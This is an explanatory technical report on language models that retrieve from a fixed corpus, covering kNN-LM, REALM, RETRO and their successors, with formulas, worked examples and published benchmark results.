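# Language models that retrieve from a fixed corpus

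## What it means to give a language model a fixed corpus

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and can use them to write text one piece at a time. An ordinary model stores everything it can state about the world in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some models also have a corpus, a fixed body of text from which a search program fetches relevant passages while the model predicts. The corpus may be English Wikipedia, which contains a few billion words and word fragments, or a sample of the web several hundred times larger. Training adapts the network to the corpus but does not change the text.

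Three designs from 2019 to 2021 set the pattern for language models that retrieve from a fixed corpus. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced kNN-LM, which blends in predictions from similar contexts. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model of the same name that learns what to retrieve. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, which reads text retrieved by a frozen search component. None of these became the standard way to build a model. Most developers still train on plain static text and add search afterwards, according to *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026), which tries to reverse that order.

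### Tokens, prediction and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are strings from a vocabulary that its builders choose in advance. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. In the vocabulary of BERT, a Google model from 2018, the name "Fermat" takes three tokens. Most of the kNN-LM experiments used BERT's vocabulary, which has 29,000 entries, while RETRO's has 128,000.

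In next-token prediction, the network sees the text so far and gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". "Blue", "green" or "clear" might well follow; "refrigerator" probably won't. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

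p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To write, the model picks a token, appends it and predicts again. kNN-LM and RETRO both work this way, as do the GPT models.

In masked prediction, a model predicts tokens hidden in a passage from the text on both sides. Guu and colleagues give the example "The ___ is the currency ___ the UK", where the answers are "pound" and "of". Grammar is enough to fill the second blank, but filling the first requires knowing a fact. BERT and REALM train on this task. Strictly speaking, a masked model is not a language model, since it doesn't assign a probability to a whole sequence, and Guu and colleagues acknowledge that they use the term loosely.

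Pretraining means training a model on one of these tasks over an enormous amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make the true tokens more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the true tokens. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples, such as pairs of questions and answers, for a particular job. A component is frozen if gradient descent doesn't change its weights.

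### How a fact gets into the weights

A network that reliably fills in "pound" as the UK's currency must encode that fact somewhere, though no single entry reads "the UK uses the pound". Nearly all the models in this report are Transformers, stacks of layers that alternate between attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. The feed-forward blocks act roughly like a lookup table in which a pattern in the text matches a stored key and makes certain continuations more likely.

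A language model can memorise only a limited amount of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports experiments on hundreds of Transformers with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights). GPT-style models memorised up to about 3.6 bits of training data per parameter, and started to generalise only once that capacity was full. At this rate, a billion parameters hold about 450 megabytes.

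Better engineering does not seem to get around the limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that the founding year of an obscure institution can't be worked out from other facts. Even after a model has narrowed it to some 500 plausible years, storing the exact year still takes about nine bits. Li put 1,400 factual questions, in seven grades of obscurity, to 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in step with the logarithm of model size. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better on facts than older ones of the same size, even though small models were catching up with much larger older ones on reasoning tests over the same period. The method's estimate of a single model's size can be off by a factor of three either way, but the trend across models is clear enough.

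### Perplexity and bits per byte

The standard score for a language model is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token. Lower perplexity is better. For example, if a model gives the three tokens of the test text "The pound is" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity on that text is 4.

- The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 3 bits.
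- Their average is 2 bits.
- Perplexity is 2² = 4.

Natural logarithms give the same perplexity, as long as the exponential uses the same base. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every true token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is computed from an average over tokens, so it depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Fewer, longer tokens are each harder to predict. On WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, the plain model underneath kNN-LM had a perplexity of 18.65, while the plain model that Borgeaud and colleagues trained for comparison with RETRO had 22.96. They attribute their higher figure to a different tokenizer and the lack of a refinement called adaptive input. Subtracting one paper's perplexity from the other's would therefore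 be a mistake.

Bits per byte is the usual remedy. It divides the total number of bits by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. "The pound is" takes 12 bytes, including spaces, and the model's total was 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits, so the score is 0.5. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula, which amounts to the average bits per token times the number of tokens, divided by the number of bytes. The score still depends on the tokenizer, which determines how many tokens each byte yields and affects how many bits the model needs for each token, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains. Borgeaud and colleagues overstate the measure's independence when they prefer it for being "tokenizer agnostic". The cleanest comparison is between systems that share a tokenizer, for instance one model with and without its corpus.

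### Finding similar text among billions of entries

A corpus is useful only if the right passage can be found quickly. The component that finds passages is called the retriever, and the one that predicts from them is called the reader. Older retrievers match words. BM25, a formula still in wide use, scores a passage by the query terms it contains, with more weight on rare ones. Newer retrievers mostly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes for a piece of text. The network is trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, credit embeddings with answering queries that simple word matching fails on, such as one about the average salary of dental hygienists in Nebraska.

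The retriever embeds the current text as a vector (a list of numbers) and looks for the stored vectors closest to it, called its nearest neighbours. It measures closeness either by ordinary distance or by inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. An exact search compares the query with every stored vector. With a billion entries, that takes a billion comparisons per query, which is too slow for a model that may need to search every few words.

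Approximate search accepts a few misses in exchange for speed. One common scheme, the inverted file, sorts the N stored points into K clusters beforehand. At query time it compares the query with the K cluster centres, picks the P nearest clusters and searches only inside those. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, a description of the most popular toolkit for the job, give the number of distances as

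K + P × N / K

if the clusters are all the same size. The minimum falls at K = √(P × N). Take a billion entries and let the search visit 10 clusters: the best K is 100,000, and the query needs 100,000 + 100,000 = 200,000 distances, a five-thousandth of the exact method's work.

Real systems do worse than this because clusters come out uneven and finer clusters force the search to visit more of them, but search time still grows slowly. Douze and colleagues timed searches on collections of up to a billion image descriptors. When they required the true nearest neighbour to come first for 90% of queries, search time grew roughly as N to the power 0.34, so a collection 100 times larger takes about five times as long to search. At 99%, the exponent is 0.45 and the larger collection takes about eight times as long.

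The main alternative to the inverted file is the graph index, which links each stored point to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) describes graphs as the state of the art for embedding search, but notes that inverted files remain in wide use at large scale. This is mostly because a graph's links take up memory on top of the vectors. Designers can also combine the two. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2023) rebuilt RETRO at NVIDIA with about four million clusters and a small graph for finding the right cluster. Their index covered 5.3 billion pieces of text and took 4 milliseconds per query.

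What counts as one entry matters as much as the algorithm. kNN-LM stores an embedding for every token in its corpus, whereas RETRO stores one for every 64 tokens. For a Wikipedia of 4 billion tokens, Borgeaud and colleagues put the storage needed at 15 terabytes for kNN-LM and 215 gigabytes for RETRO. Khandelwal and colleagues compress each embedding to 64 bytes, which would reduce the 15 terabytes to around 256 gigabytes. RETRO's largest corpus, nearly 1.8 trillion tokens, has 28 billion entries, and a search takes about 10 milliseconds. Douze and colleagues have indexed 1.5 trillion vectors, and a query takes about a second even with 20 servers.

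### What training changes and what stays fixed

Gradient descent doesn't change the text in any of these systems, but in some it changes the retriever. REALM, for example, trains its retriever to give higher scores to passages that improve the prediction. Once the retriever changes, the stored embeddings no longer match it and have to be recomputed. RETRO and kNN-LM avoid this by keeping their retrievers frozen. RETRO computes its embeddings once with a pretrained BERT, and kNN-LM uses the trained language model's internal representations as embeddings.

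A second choice is whether to train the reader to use retrieval. Guu and colleagues trained theirs with retrieved passages from pretraining onwards. Borgeaud and colleagues did the same, and also showed that one can add retrieval to a finished model by training only the new parts. kNN-LM leaves the reader unchanged, as does the simplest arrangement, in which a frozen retriever places passages before the question. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement, with five passages at a time, to study models pretrained without retrieval.

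Two designs from 2026 make the retriever and reader less distinct. In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the language model is its own retriever. At a special marker, its internal state serves as the query, and the search returns a short factual phrase. QueryLM (Ponkshe and colleagues, 2026) writes its queries in words and sends them to an ordinary keyword index.

| Model | Corpus size | Unit retrieved | Retriever | Where retrieved text enters |
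|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM (2019) | Up to about 3 billion tokens | One token, found by the context before it | Frozen; the language model's own embeddings | The output probabilities |
| REALM (2020) | 13 million Wikipedia passages | A passage of up to 288 word pieces | Trainable, together with the reader | The input, joined to the text |
| RETRO (2021) | 600 billion tokens in training, 1.75 trillion in testing | 64 tokens plus the 64 that follow | Frozen BERT | The network's inner layers, through attention |
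| Co-LMLM (2026) | 240 million facts from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with web text | A short factual phrase | Trainable, inside the language model | The running text, after a marker |
| QueryLM (2026) | 134 million web documents in training | Sentences that match the query's keywords | BM25, with nothing to train; the model learns to write queries | The running text, after the query |

The corpus is fixed in the sense that training does not change it. Its owner can still add, correct or delete documents at any time, or replace the corpus altogether. Ponkshe and colleagues replace it with a live web search engine when they test QueryLM, which takes the model outside the fixed-corpus setting.

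### Three hopes for the design

Builders of these systems hope, first, for more knowledge per parameter. Borgeaud and colleagues observe that a larger model gains both by doing more computation and by memorising more, and they want to increase each separately. If rare facts take up parameters at the rate Li measured, moving them to disk should allow a much smaller network. Feldman and colleagues object that most retrieval methods add outside text but leave the knowledge in the parameters largely intact, so they train Co-LMLM not to memorise the facts it can look up.

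The second hope is that retrieval will make the source of an answer visible, since people can read a retrieved passage but can't read a fact off a weight matrix. Guu and colleagues regard this as crucial for question answering, where users want to know where an answer came from before they trust it. However, a model can be given a passage and still produce the answer from its weights, so showing the passage doesn't prove that the answer came from it.

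Third, the corpus can be updated without retraining the model. Borgeaud and colleagues expect that replacing the database, which takes orders of magnitude less compute than training a new model, may be enough to keep a system current. They also see it as a way to remove private or offensive material, but warn that a model that can retrieve from its whole training set can copy from it directly, which makes the privacy problem worse until that material is removed. RETRO retrieves from much the same text it trained on, so deleting a document from the database does not remove what the model's weights learned from it.

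## kNN-LM, which blends in predictions from similar contexts

The simplest way to give a language model a corpus is to leave the model unchanged and blend its prediction of each next token with one drawn from the corpus. kNN-LM, named after its k nearest neighbours, does this. A language model first turns the text so far into a vector, then turns that vector into a prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues based kNN-LM on the suspicion that the first step is easier. Any English speaker can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" should have the same continuations, even without knowing what those are. If a trained model already gives such contexts similar vectors, a search for similar vectors can find what came next in each context.

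### Three formulas and an example

Building the datastore takes one pass over the corpus and no training. At every position, a program saves the vector that the model computes for the context (the key) and the token that came next (the value). Writing f(c) for the vector of context c, the datastore is

(K, V) = { (f(cᵢ), wᵢ) }, for every context cᵢ in the corpus and its next token wᵢ

The datastore is very large because it has one entry per token, but it is quick to build. Indexing the 103 million entries for WikiText-103 took about two hours on a single processor.

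At test time, the model computes f(x) for the current text x, and the search returns the k keys closest to it. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024. Each neighbour votes for its stored token, and closer neighbours count for more:

p_kNN(y | x) = [sum of exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours whose token is y] ÷ [sum of exp(−dᵢ) over all k neighbours]

Here dᵢ is the squared distance between the neighbour's key and f(x). The third formula mixes the vote with the model's own distribution:

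p(y | x) = λ × p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_LM(y | x)

The mixing weight λ is the same for every token. On WikiText-103, 0.25 worked best.

Suppose k is 3 and the neighbours lie at distances 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553. If the true token follows the first and third neighbours, its probability from the neighbours is (0.368 + 0.050) / 0.553, or about 0.755. If the model's own probability is 0.1 and λ is 0.25, the blended probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.1, or about 0.26. The loss on the token falls from 3.3 bits to 1.9.

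If all three neighbours had predicted a different word, the blended probability would have been 0.075 and the loss 3.7 bits. At λ = 0.25, unhelpful neighbours add at most 0.42 bits to the loss, while good ones can reduce it by far more. Much of what researchers later found about kNN-LM follows from this asymmetry.

### The 2019 results

All the models in these experiments were Transformers with 247 million parameters.

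| Test text | Model trained on | Datastore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | None | 18.65 |
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | The same training text | 16.12 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | None | 19.59 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | None | 15.17 |
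| Books | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | None | 34.84 |
| Books | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | Books | None | 11.89 |

The strangest result is on WikiText-103, where perplexity fell by two and a half points even though the datastore contained only text the model had already trained on.

On Wikipedia, searching 3 billion tokens gave better predictions than training on them, and a datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to outperform training on all 3 billion. This may be partly because the network is too small to memorise the corpus. GPT-style models memorise 3.6 bits per parameter, so 247 million parameters hold about 110 megabytes, a tiny part of Wikipedia.

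The books experiment tested whether a new datastore can adapt a model to a new kind of text. With λ raised to 0.65, retrieval closed more than half of the gap to a model trained on books, but that model still performed much better.

### Why it helps on text the model has already seen

Better memory of the training text does not seem to explain most of the datastore's benefit. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this by training the same Transformer without dropout, a technique that discourages memorisation, until it predicted its training text perfectly. Blending this model with the original improved validation perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore.

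Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found a better explanation for about half of the gain. They noticed that the vote has the same form as a model's ordinary last step. A plain model compares its final vector, the output of the network's last feed-forward block, with one stored vector per vocabulary entry. kNN-LM compares the input to that block with thousands of stored vectors per entry.

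So Xu and colleagues replaced the datastore with a second output matrix that has just one row per vocabulary entry. They trained it on that earlier vector and froze everything else. Their base model had a perplexity of 21.75, which kNN-LM lowered to 19.10. Blending in the second matrix lowered it to 20.35 without any retrieval, which they put at about 55% of kNN-LM's gain.

The rest of the gain seems to need the stored contexts. Giving the trained matrix more rows per word didn't close the gap, whereas perplexity kept falling as the datastore grew to its full size. Oddly, approximate search gave lower perplexity than exact search (19.17 against 19.74), perhaps because inexact matches keep the predictions from fitting the training text too closely. Near-repeats of the test text also contribute to the gain. When Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can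 you?*, removed stored contexts that shared runs of eight or more words with the test text, kNN-LM lowered perplexity only from 18.65 to 18.05.

When the datastore holds text that is new to the model, the obvious alternative to kNN-LM is to train the model further on that text. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on WikiText-103 with four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose training data left out Wikipedia. For the smallest, kNN-LM lowered perplexity from 24.89 to 15.62, and further training lowered it to 14.76. For the largest, kNN-LM lowered it from 14.39 to 11.30, and further training lowered it to 10.16. Further training gave lower perplexity at all four sizes, which makes the 2019 Wikipedia result look less general than it did at the time. But further training also reduced average accuracy on nine other language tasks from 67% to 61%, while kNN-LM left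 it almost unchanged.

### Most tokens get slightly worse

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so large improvements on a few tokens can lower it even when most predictions don't improve. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that retrieval lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 from 14.8 to 12.6 on validation text but improved the prediction of only 42% of test tokens.

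One of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples shows how that can happen. In a test passage about thousands of people gathering on Anzac Day "to honour" others, the model gave "honour" a probability of 0.025. The datastore held a near-copy of the passage, so the vote gave "honour" 0.995. At λ = 0.25 the blend is 0.27, which lowers the loss on that word by 3.4 bits, enough to offset eight useless votes at their worst.

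When a model generates its own text, a few excellent predictions don't make up for many slightly worse ones. In the same 2023 experiments, three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations, and they preferred plain GPT-2 51% of the time and kNN-LM 49%. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, so the test could easily have missed a small difference, but it showed no sign of the improvement that the perplexity figures would suggest. The retrieved contexts' votes for the next word also became more spread out as the generated text got longer, probably because the search was now based on the model's own writing.

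One partial remedy is to vary λ across queries. Drozdov and colleagues sorted queries into 32 groups by how similar the best neighbour was and tuned a separate λ for each group. Perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 16.12 to 15.50.

### Rare words

Khandelwal and colleagues looked through examples by hand and concluded that kNN-LM helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts. In one example, the vote correctly favoured "Carmen" after "Bizet's". Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, using the largest GPT-2 and a new split of WikiText-103 with more rare tokens in the test text. They found instead that, on average, the vote gave rare target tokens a lower probability than the model did, most clearly for tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in the datastore.

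"FreeBSD", for instance, occurs six times in the datastore, and the vote gave it a probability of 0.03, against the model's 0.32. For "song", which occurs 67,141 times, the vote did better than the model (0.53 against 0.42). The vote does worse on rare tokens partly because six stored entries can supply at most six of the 1,024 votes. For tokens with fewer than ten occurrences, the search also missed every occurrence more than half the time. The keys of rare tokens are scattered among those of other tokens, and compressing the datastore distorts them more.

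Nishida and colleagues compared average probabilities, which don't determine perplexity, so blending in predictions that are worse on average can still lower it. Retrieval did lower perplexity on their new split, from 17.30 to 15.68, though by much less than on the original split (14.37 to 10.74).

Retrieval can still help with sentences that contain rare words. In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and counted how often the models gave the grammatical one the higher probability. On relative clauses with rare words, the largest GPT-2 was right 41% of the time, worse than guessing, and kNN retrieval raised this to 70%. With common words, retrieval raised accuracy from 89% to 95%, so the gap between common and rare words shrank from 48 points to 25. The benefit came mainly from retrieving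 sentences with the same grammatical structure, and retrieving sentences that were similar only in meaning helped little. This is compatible with the finding on rare tokens, because a datastore can supply a sentence pattern even when it can't supply the rare word.

### Reasoning fails even when retrieval succeeds

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tried kNN-LM on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Meta's Llama-2-7B. They used two datastores, one with 610 million tokens of general text and the other with 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks.

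Perplexity fell when the datastore matched the test text and rose otherwise. On the textbooks, Llama 2's perplexity went from 7.90 to 7.23 with the mathematics datastore, and to 8.75 with the general one. Results on simple classification tasks mostly improved a little, but results on reasoning tasks mostly got worse, even with the datastore built for them. Llama 2 on its own solved 14.8% of the school problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 13.5% with the textbooks and 12.1% with the general text.

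kNN-LM can turn a correct answer into a wrong one because similar contexts are often followed by the same kind of word but not the same word. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the plain model correctly answered "Tesco". kNN-LM answered "Asda" because the datastore contained a context ending in "Supermarket giant", followed by "Asda". Another question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked for the total. kNN-LM retrieved unrelated contexts that were also followed by a number, which changed the correct answer of 11 to 10.

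Geng and colleagues then made retrieval perfect by building datastores from the benchmarks themselves, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 24% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 25% to 50% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two documents. On OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice science test, it rose from 56% to 96%. They conclude that bad retrieval can't be the whole problem.

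Some of the shortfall may come from the small mixing weights, though, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, with every retrieved neighbour pointing to the right token, a wrong token still wins if the model gives it a probability more than 0.43 higher than the right one's. A larger weight would fix that case but make other predictions worse. Tuning the weight, λ, on HotpotQA with the ordinary datastore gave a best value close to zero.

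They think it unlikely, though not impossible, that a larger datastore of general web text would improve reasoning. Later question-answering results give little reason to disagree. In *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025), kNN-LM with a Wikipedia datastore of 5 billion tokens raised Llama 2's average on five question-answering tests from 32.8 to 33.2.

### Training a network to imitate the vote

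The search also slows the model down. Cao and colleagues measured kNN-LM at 2.17 times the running time of the plain model. Their Memory Decoder replaces the search with a small Transformer. To train it, they run the search once for every context in the corpus and save the votes. The Transformer learns to reproduce those votes while also learning ordinary next-token prediction. At test time, its output replaces p_kNN in the third formula.

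With this memory, the smallest GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 13.36 on WikiText-103, better than both kNN-LM and further training. The largest reached 10.93, better than kNN-LM but not further training. Running time was 1.28 times that of the plain model.

*Memory Decoder at Scale* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a corpus of 207 billion tokens. A 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, paired with a memory of 6.9 billion parameters, averaged 37.34 on 17 benchmarks, while a plain Pythia with 12 billion parameters averaged 37.24. The memory started out as a copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, which scores 36.30 by itself, so the result is less striking than it sounds. A fairer test compared two add-on networks of the same size, with the same training text and computing budget. On a biology benchmark, the one that learned from the votes scored 23.2 and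 the one that learned only from next tokens scored 13.0. On a law benchmark, the scores were closer, at 30.8 and 29.1. So networks do seem to learn something from the votes that they don't learn from the raw text, at least in some fields.

These successors don't use the corpus at test time, so users can no longer change what the system retrieves by editing a file. In kNN-LM, each neighbor that contributes to a prediction still comes from a known position in a known text. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses the same kind of datastore to attribute individual tokens to their sources.

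## REALM, which learns what to retrieve

kNN-LM searches with vectors that a language model learned for predicting the next word, and no part of its training rewards a good search. REALM trains the search itself. Guu and colleagues, at Google, wanted a retriever that could learn from ordinary text, without people marking which passage answers which question. They used the prediction as the training signal. If a passage makes a hidden word easier to predict than the other candidates do, training raises that passage's score, and if it helps less than the others, training lowers it.

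### From a masked sentence to a prediction

REALM has an encoder for sentences, an encoder for passages and a reader, with about 330 million parameters in all. Its corpus is English Wikipedia as of December 2018, which Guu and colleagues split into just over 13 million passages.

1. The training program takes a sentence x and hides a span y in it, such as a name or a date.
2. The sentence encoder turns the masked sentence into a vector.
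3. The retriever scores passages by the inner product of this vector with each passage's stored vector. An approximate search finds the highest scores without going through all 13 million.
4. The reader takes the masked sentence together with one retrieved passage and gives the hidden span a probability. It does this separately for each of eight candidates.
5. The model adds up the eight probabilities, weighting each by the passage's retrieval probability.

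In symbols, the score of passage z is

f(x, z) = Embed_input(x) · Embed_doc(z)

A softmax turns the scores into retrieval probabilities:

p(z | x) = exp f(x, z) ÷ [sum of exp f(x, z′) over all passages z′]

The probability of the hidden span is then

p(y | x) = sum over passages z of p(y | z, x) × p(z | x)

Statisticians call this quantity a marginal likelihood. The right passage isn't labeled, so in principle the formula averages over every passage in the corpus. Guu and colleagues sum over only the eight candidates, reasoning that nearly every other passage has a retrieval probability close to zero.

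In one example from the REALM paper, the model must fill in the word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that a straightedge and compass are enough to draw an equilateral triangle "because 3 is a ___ prime". BERT, which has no retrieval, gives "Fermat" a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴. REALM retrieves a passage explaining that 257 is a Fermat prime, so a regular polygon with 257 sides can be constructed with a compass. With this passage, the reader's probability for "Fermat" rounds to 1.0. Averaged over all eight candidate passages, weighted by their retrieval probabilities, it is 0.129, about ten trillion times higher than BERT's. The retriever must therefore have given this passage a probability of at most about 0.13, with most of the weight going to passages that helped little.

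### How the prediction trains the retriever

Gradient descent raises log p(y | x) by changing the weights of both the reader and the retriever. For the retriever, the gradient is

∇ log p(y | x) = sum over z of r(z) × ∇f(x, z)

r(z) = [p(y | z, x) ÷ p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x)

The sign of r(z) determines whether training raises or lowers the score of passage z, and its magnitude determines how strongly. The score rises exactly when the passage gives the hidden span a higher probability than the weighted average over the candidates.

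Suppose there are three candidates:

| Passage | Retrieval probability | Probability of the answer, given the passage | Product | r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | +0.42 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.12 |

The products add up to 0.25, the overall probability of the answer. For passage B, 0.6 ÷ 0.25 is 2.4, and (2.4 − 1) × 0.3 is 0.42. A and C are equally unhelpful, but A's score falls further because the retriever gave it more weight. If the three scores changed by exactly these amounts, the retrieval probabilities would become 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18, and the probability of the answer would rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

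The three updates add up to zero, and this is always so. By Bayes' rule, r(z) equals

p(z | x, y) − p(z | x)

which is the probability of the passage once the answer is known, minus its probability beforehand. In the example, the probabilities after seeing the answer are 0.20, 0.72 and 0.08. Each step moves the retriever towards them. Guu and colleagues also work out the extreme case, in which one passage gives the answer a probability of 1 and all the others give it 0. The gradient is then identical to that of ordinary supervised training with that passage labelled as correct.

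The formula also shows how learning can fail. If the reader ignores the passages, p(y | z, x) is the same for all of them, so every r(z) is zero and the retriever learns nothing. A passage outside the top eight isn't in the sum, so no training step raises its score directly, even if it would have been useful.

### Four safeguards

Guu and colleagues added four devices to keep the retriever learning something useful.

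An untrained retriever returns irrelevant passages, so the reader learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no gradient to improve from. Guu and colleagues therefore first trained the two encoders on the Inverse Cloze Task, in which the retriever picks out the passage that a given sentence came from. The task comes from *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019), which introduced the question-answering system ORQA and described learning retrieval from scratch as impractical. The reader starts as an ordinary pretrained BERT.

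**Masking names and dates.** BERT hides tokens at random, and many of them can be predicted from grammar alone. A retrieved passage can't help much with those, so the retriever learns little from them. REALM instead hides names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", which Guu and colleagues call salient spans. A tagging program finds the names, and a text pattern finds the dates.

The model can sometimes predict even a name without retrieval, so one of the eight candidates is always an empty "null document". When retrieval isn't needed, the retriever can assign probability to this document instead of to an irrelevant passage. The null document also provides a baseline for measuring how much a real passage influenced a prediction.

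When a training sentence comes from Wikipedia, which is also the retrieval corpus, REALM excludes the sentence's source passage from the candidates. That passage contains the masked words, so the reader could copy the answer from it, and the resulting large gradient would teach the retriever to look for exact word matches.

### Why the index goes stale

The passage encoder produces the stored vectors. Every training step changes this encoder, so the search soon compares the current sentence encoder's vectors with outdated passage vectors.

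Guu and colleagues deal with this by running two jobs in parallel. A trainer updates the model on 64 of Google's TPU chips and sends a copy of its weights to an index builder, which uses 16 more to re-embed all 13 million passages. When the new index is ready, the trainer switches to it and sends a newer copy of the weights. One round takes about 500 training steps, so the index in use is roughly 500 to 1,000 steps old.

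A stale index does limited harm because it only chooses the candidate passages. The trainer re-embeds them with its current weights before computing retrieval probabilities and gradients. The index can therefore miss a good passage, but it can't distort the scores of the passages it finds.

Refreshing the index takes a lot of computation. REALM's pretraining runs for 200,000 steps, with about 400 refreshes and more than 5 billion passage embeddings. Between two refreshes, the reader processes about 2 million sentence-passage pairs (512 sentences per step, with eight candidate passages each), while the index builder embeds 13 million passages.

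For the later fine-tuning on questions, Guu and colleagues built the index once and kept the passage encoder fixed, so the question encoder was the only part of the retriever they continued to train. They note that refreshing the index at this stage might have improved the results.

### Ablations on Natural Questions

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much it matters. Guu and colleagues ran their ablations on the development set of Natural Questions. They report exact match, the share of questions for which the fine-tuned system's answer matches a reference answer, and recall, how often the correct answer appears in the top five retrieved passages before any fine-tuning.

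| Version | Exact match (%) | Recall in top 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full REALM | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| REALM's retriever, reader reset to its starting point | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| REALM's reader, retriever reset to its starting point | 35.3 | 13.9 |
| Both reset (ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |
| Random spans masked | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Random tokens masked | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Index 30 times staler | 28.7 | 15.1 |

Most of REALM's gain over ORQA comes from the retriever. Using only the trained retriever raises exact match by 6.1 points, and using only the trained reader raises it by 4.0. Using both raises it by 6.9 points, so the two gains largely overlap.

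REALM's performance depends heavily on which tokens are masked. When they are chosen at random, as in BERT, REALM scores only one point higher than ORQA. Earlier work on BERT-style models without retrieval found little benefit from masking names, so the effect seems specific to training a retriever.

Making the index 30 times staler means refreshing it about every 15,000 steps, or about 13 times in the whole run. The result is worse than with no REALM pretraining, and recall barely rises above its starting point of 13.9%. Guu and colleagues don't explain why the result ends up below ORQA's. A plausible reason is that the reader was trained on poor passages for so long that it learned to ignore them. Guu and colleagues suggest that refreshing more often than every 500 steps could help further.

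These figures may understate what the design can do. According to Zhao and colleagues, Balachandran and colleagues later tuned REALM thoroughly on several question-answering tasks and found that the original had not been trained enough during fine-tuning.

### RAG, EMDR² and Atlas

Later systems kept the idea of judging a passage by its effect on the prediction and changed almost everything else.

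*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAG, a name that people now use for almost any system that retrieves text and writes an answer from it. RAG maximises the same marginal likelihood as REALM, but it trains only the question encoder and the reader. The passage encoder and the index of 21 million Wikipedia passages stay fixed. Lewis and colleagues got strong results without refreshing the index, partly because they started from DPR, a good retriever already trained on questions paired with passages that contain the answers. RAG avoids re-embedding the passages, but it depends on the labels that Guu and colleagues wanted to do without.

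RAG comes in two versions. RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer for each passage and then averages, while RAG-Token averages over the passages separately for each token. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and two passages have a retrieval probability of 0.5 each. One passage gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. RAG-Sequence gives the answer a probability of 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging per token lets the model combine passages. When RAG-Token wrote a quiz question about Hemingway, it relied on one passage for the title "A Farewell to Arms" and on another for "The Sun Also Rises".

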